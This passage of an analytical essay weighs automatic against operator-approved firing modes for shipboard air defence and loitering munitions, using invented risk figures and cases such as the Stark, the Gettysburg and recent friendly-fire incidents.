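Even when the doubt is smaller, the rules on proportionality and feasible precautions apply, so the captain may have to block off the air route although automatic mode already has the lower total risk. The captain has much more legal freedom to add up the risks to friendly military aircraft.

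### When the error rate is only a range

The captain will rarely know whether the error rate is one in 100,000 or one in 20,000. One approach is to give each possibility a probability and choose the mode with the lower expected loss. Suppose the captain is 80% sure of the lower rate, and again treats a hit and a wrong engagement as equally bad. Automatic mode then adds 0.8 × 0.009 + 0.2 × 0.049 = 0.017 wrong engagements and prevents 0.015 hits. Semi-automatic mode is therefore slightly better, even though the captain thinks automatic mode is probably safer, because the higher error rate would do so much more damage. A 15% chance of the higher rate is enough to make the modes equal.

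This method uses everything the captain knows and gives a small chance of a serious fault its proper weight. But the probabilities may be little more than guesses. An officer who put the chance of the higher rate at 10% would choose automatic mode and one who put it at 20% would not, and neither could prove the other wrong. Writing the figure down at least lets other officers challenge it.

A captain who distrusts guesses about how likely each error rate is can instead choose the mode whose worst case is least bad. In the worst case, an error rate of one in 20,000, the expected total of hits and wrong engagements is 0.055 in automatic mode and 0.021 in semi-automatic mode, so the captain would choose semi-automatic. This rule also protects people from a fault that the testers missed.

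But the captain may not know the chance of a missile attack either. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the worst case for both modes includes a 30% chance of attack. Semi-automatic mode then causes a total of 0.121 and automatic mode 0.080, so automatic is the better choice under the same rule. The answer depends on the ends of the ranges, which usually have the least evidence behind them. An officer who considers only the worst wrong engagement will nearly always hold fire, while one who considers only the worst missile attack will nearly always use automatic. After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, commanders guarded so strictly against another that they practically took the system out of the war.

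### Steps that can be undone

The captain can limit automatic mode to part of the sky, part of the night, or some of the ship's interceptors, though both methods treat the choice as all or nothing. The best of these limits reduce the danger whichever error rate is correct.

Suppose 80% of the missile threat comes from a sector that contains only 10% of the friendly and civilian tracks. If the captain uses automatic mode there and semi-automatic mode everywhere else, the ship keeps most of the benefit, preventing 0.012 hits. This arrangement adds only 0.0009 wrong engagements at the lower error rate and 0.0049 at the higher one, so the captain no longer has to know which rate is right. The enemy may notice the arrangement and attack from another direction, so it works best when geography limits where missiles can come from.

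Using automatic mode for a shorter time helps only if the captain picks the right time. Suppose intelligence officers warn of a raid in the next 20 minutes, with a 20% chance of a missile, and only 40 other tracks are in range. On average, automatic mode then prevents 0.06 hits and adds at most 0.002 wrong engagements. The captain could switch it on for the raid and off afterwards, although a false warning would remove most of the benefit.

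Limiting the number of interceptors also limits the defence. The *Stark* faced two missiles within 30 seconds, and a system with permission to fire once could have stopped at most one.

The captain can also start in semi-automatic mode and record every engagement the system proposes. If it would carry out the same engagements in automatic mode, the crew can learn its error rate without letting it fire by itself, provided they find out afterwards what each track really was.

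A captain who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the system has the higher error rate would need about ten nights of 1,000 tracks each, with no false proposals, to bring that chance down to 14%, just low enough to make automatic mode the better choice. One false proposal on the first night would raise it to about 55%. Ten ships with the same software and similar traffic could collect ten nights of evidence in one. But the crew would learn little from quiet nights about how the system behaves under jamming. The enemy may also attack while the crew is still learning, and a missile hit, unlike a change of mode, can't be undone.

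Some steps make a ship readier to fire without adding much risk to an innocent pilot. Three days before the attack on the *Stark*, an Iraqi fighter came within 39 miles of the destroyer *Coontz*. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the crew asked the fighter to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the fighter, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The fighter never turned towards the ship. The crew could have reversed all of these precautions within minutes, though the incident does not show that they prevented an attack.

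The *Stark*'s orders called for the same approach: "Do not stop after just one step". About six minutes before the first missile hit, a sailor asked permission to send the standard radio warning. The officer in charge answered, "No, wait". The crew sent its first warning about five minutes later, when a missile was already on its way.

### Mass attacks in 2025 and 2026

In the invented example, the enemy probably fires nothing, but recent wars have often been very different. A Russian missile and drone attack on Kyiv in November 2025 killed six people and injured at least 35 (Stepanenko, 2025, *Russian drone and missile attack on Kyiv kills 6*). In August 2026, Russia launched about 2,800 jet-powered drones at Ukraine, eight times as many as in June, according to *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24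 Media. Faster drones leave operators less time to approve each shot. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, more than 1,500 missiles and drones were reportedly launched at the United Arab Emirates alone.

If 20 missiles were certain to come during the night and the other figures stayed the same, automatic mode would prevent six hits. It would add at most 0.049 wrong engagements, so the captain would hardly need to know the exact error rate. The law's rule on doubt would also be easier to satisfy, because almost everything the system fired at would be a missile.

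But the other figures may not stay the same, because people also make more mistakes during a raid. On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, though all six aircrew survived (CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026)). People familiar with the case blamed at least one Kuwaiti fighter jet, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. On 4 December, a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz just after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles in the area. The preliminary finding is that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, but it is unclear whether anything hit the jet (Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026)).

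The crew of the *Gettysburg* was also defending against missile attacks when it shot down a US jet in 2024. Investigators found that the crew had relied too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

A person aboard the *Gettysburg* decided to fire, and a person probably did in the two cases from 2026 as well. These cases therefore don't show the error rate of automatic modes, but they suggest that one wrong engagement in a million is too optimistic for a tired crew in a raid. If the error rate in semi-automatic mode were also one in 100,000, choosing automatic would add no wrong engagements. Nobody has published how many friendly aircraft these forces tracked without firing, so the real rate is unknown.

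Confusion between friend and enemy can also lead to a missed threat. In January 2024 a drone killed US troops at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. Early reports suggested that it might have been mistaken for a returning American drone (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). A rule to hold fire whenever a track might be friendly can therefore lead to deaths at the base.

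Commanders sometimes let a missile through on purpose. Crews don't fire at a ballistic missile that is going to land in empty desert because "we're not defending dirt", as David Shank, a retired colonel who commanded a Patriot battalion, told The War Zone in *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages*. A Patriot interceptor costs $3 million to $5 million, and Shank said planners used to calculate the day each site would run out of interceptors.

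Suppose a battery has 16 interceptors and fires two at each target. Ten missiles are coming, three of them headed for empty desert. If the battery ignores those three, it can engage the other seven. If it fires at the first eight to arrive, and these include the three harmless ones, it will have no interceptors left for two dangerous missiles. In a long campaign, an automatic mode that fires at everything can therefore leave the battery unable to engage real threats, even if it never hits a friendly aircraft. A warship's captain has less room to be selective, because a missile homing on the ship can't safely be ignored.

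Shank described a human directing each engagement, so the defence against these barrages is not straightforward evidence for automatic modes. He also stressed that no system stops every attack.

### A loitering munition over a town

The comparison usually gives a different result for a weapon that searches for targets on land. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a unit sends loitering munitions over a town where there is a 30% chance that an enemy rocket launcher is present, and that they will pass over 2,000 civilian vehicles. If the munitions attack without an operator's approval, they destroy the launcher 80% of the time when it is there, and wrongly attack one civilian vehicle in 10,000. If an operator approves each attack, they destroy the launcher 60% of the time when it is there, and wrongly attack one civilian vehicle in 100,000.

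Autonomy then destroys 0.06 more launchers on average and causes 0.18 more wrong attacks, so three civilian vehicles are attacked for each additional launcher destroyed. In the warship example, at the lower error rate, automatic mode caused 0.6 wrong engagements for each missile hit it prevented.

The harm from not firing is also less certain. If a ship's crew fails to stop an incoming missile, it will probably hit them within seconds. If the operator doesn't fire at the launcher, it may move away, run out of rockets, or still be there when the next drone arrives. The operator can usually wait for a better look, so the unit can often reverse a decision to hold fire. That also gives the unit less excuse for a mistake. Rebera and Wood argue that soldiers who fight without danger to themselves should get complex decisions right more often, and may deserve blame for oversights that we would forgive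 on a battlefield.

The case for autonomy would be stronger if the launcher were about to fire at a city. If it were not destroyed, it could kill civilians too, perhaps more than the munitions would. But a 30% chance that the launcher is somewhere in the town would not be enough to justify autonomy. The commander would need evidence that it was nearly ready to fire and that an operator could not approve the attack in time.
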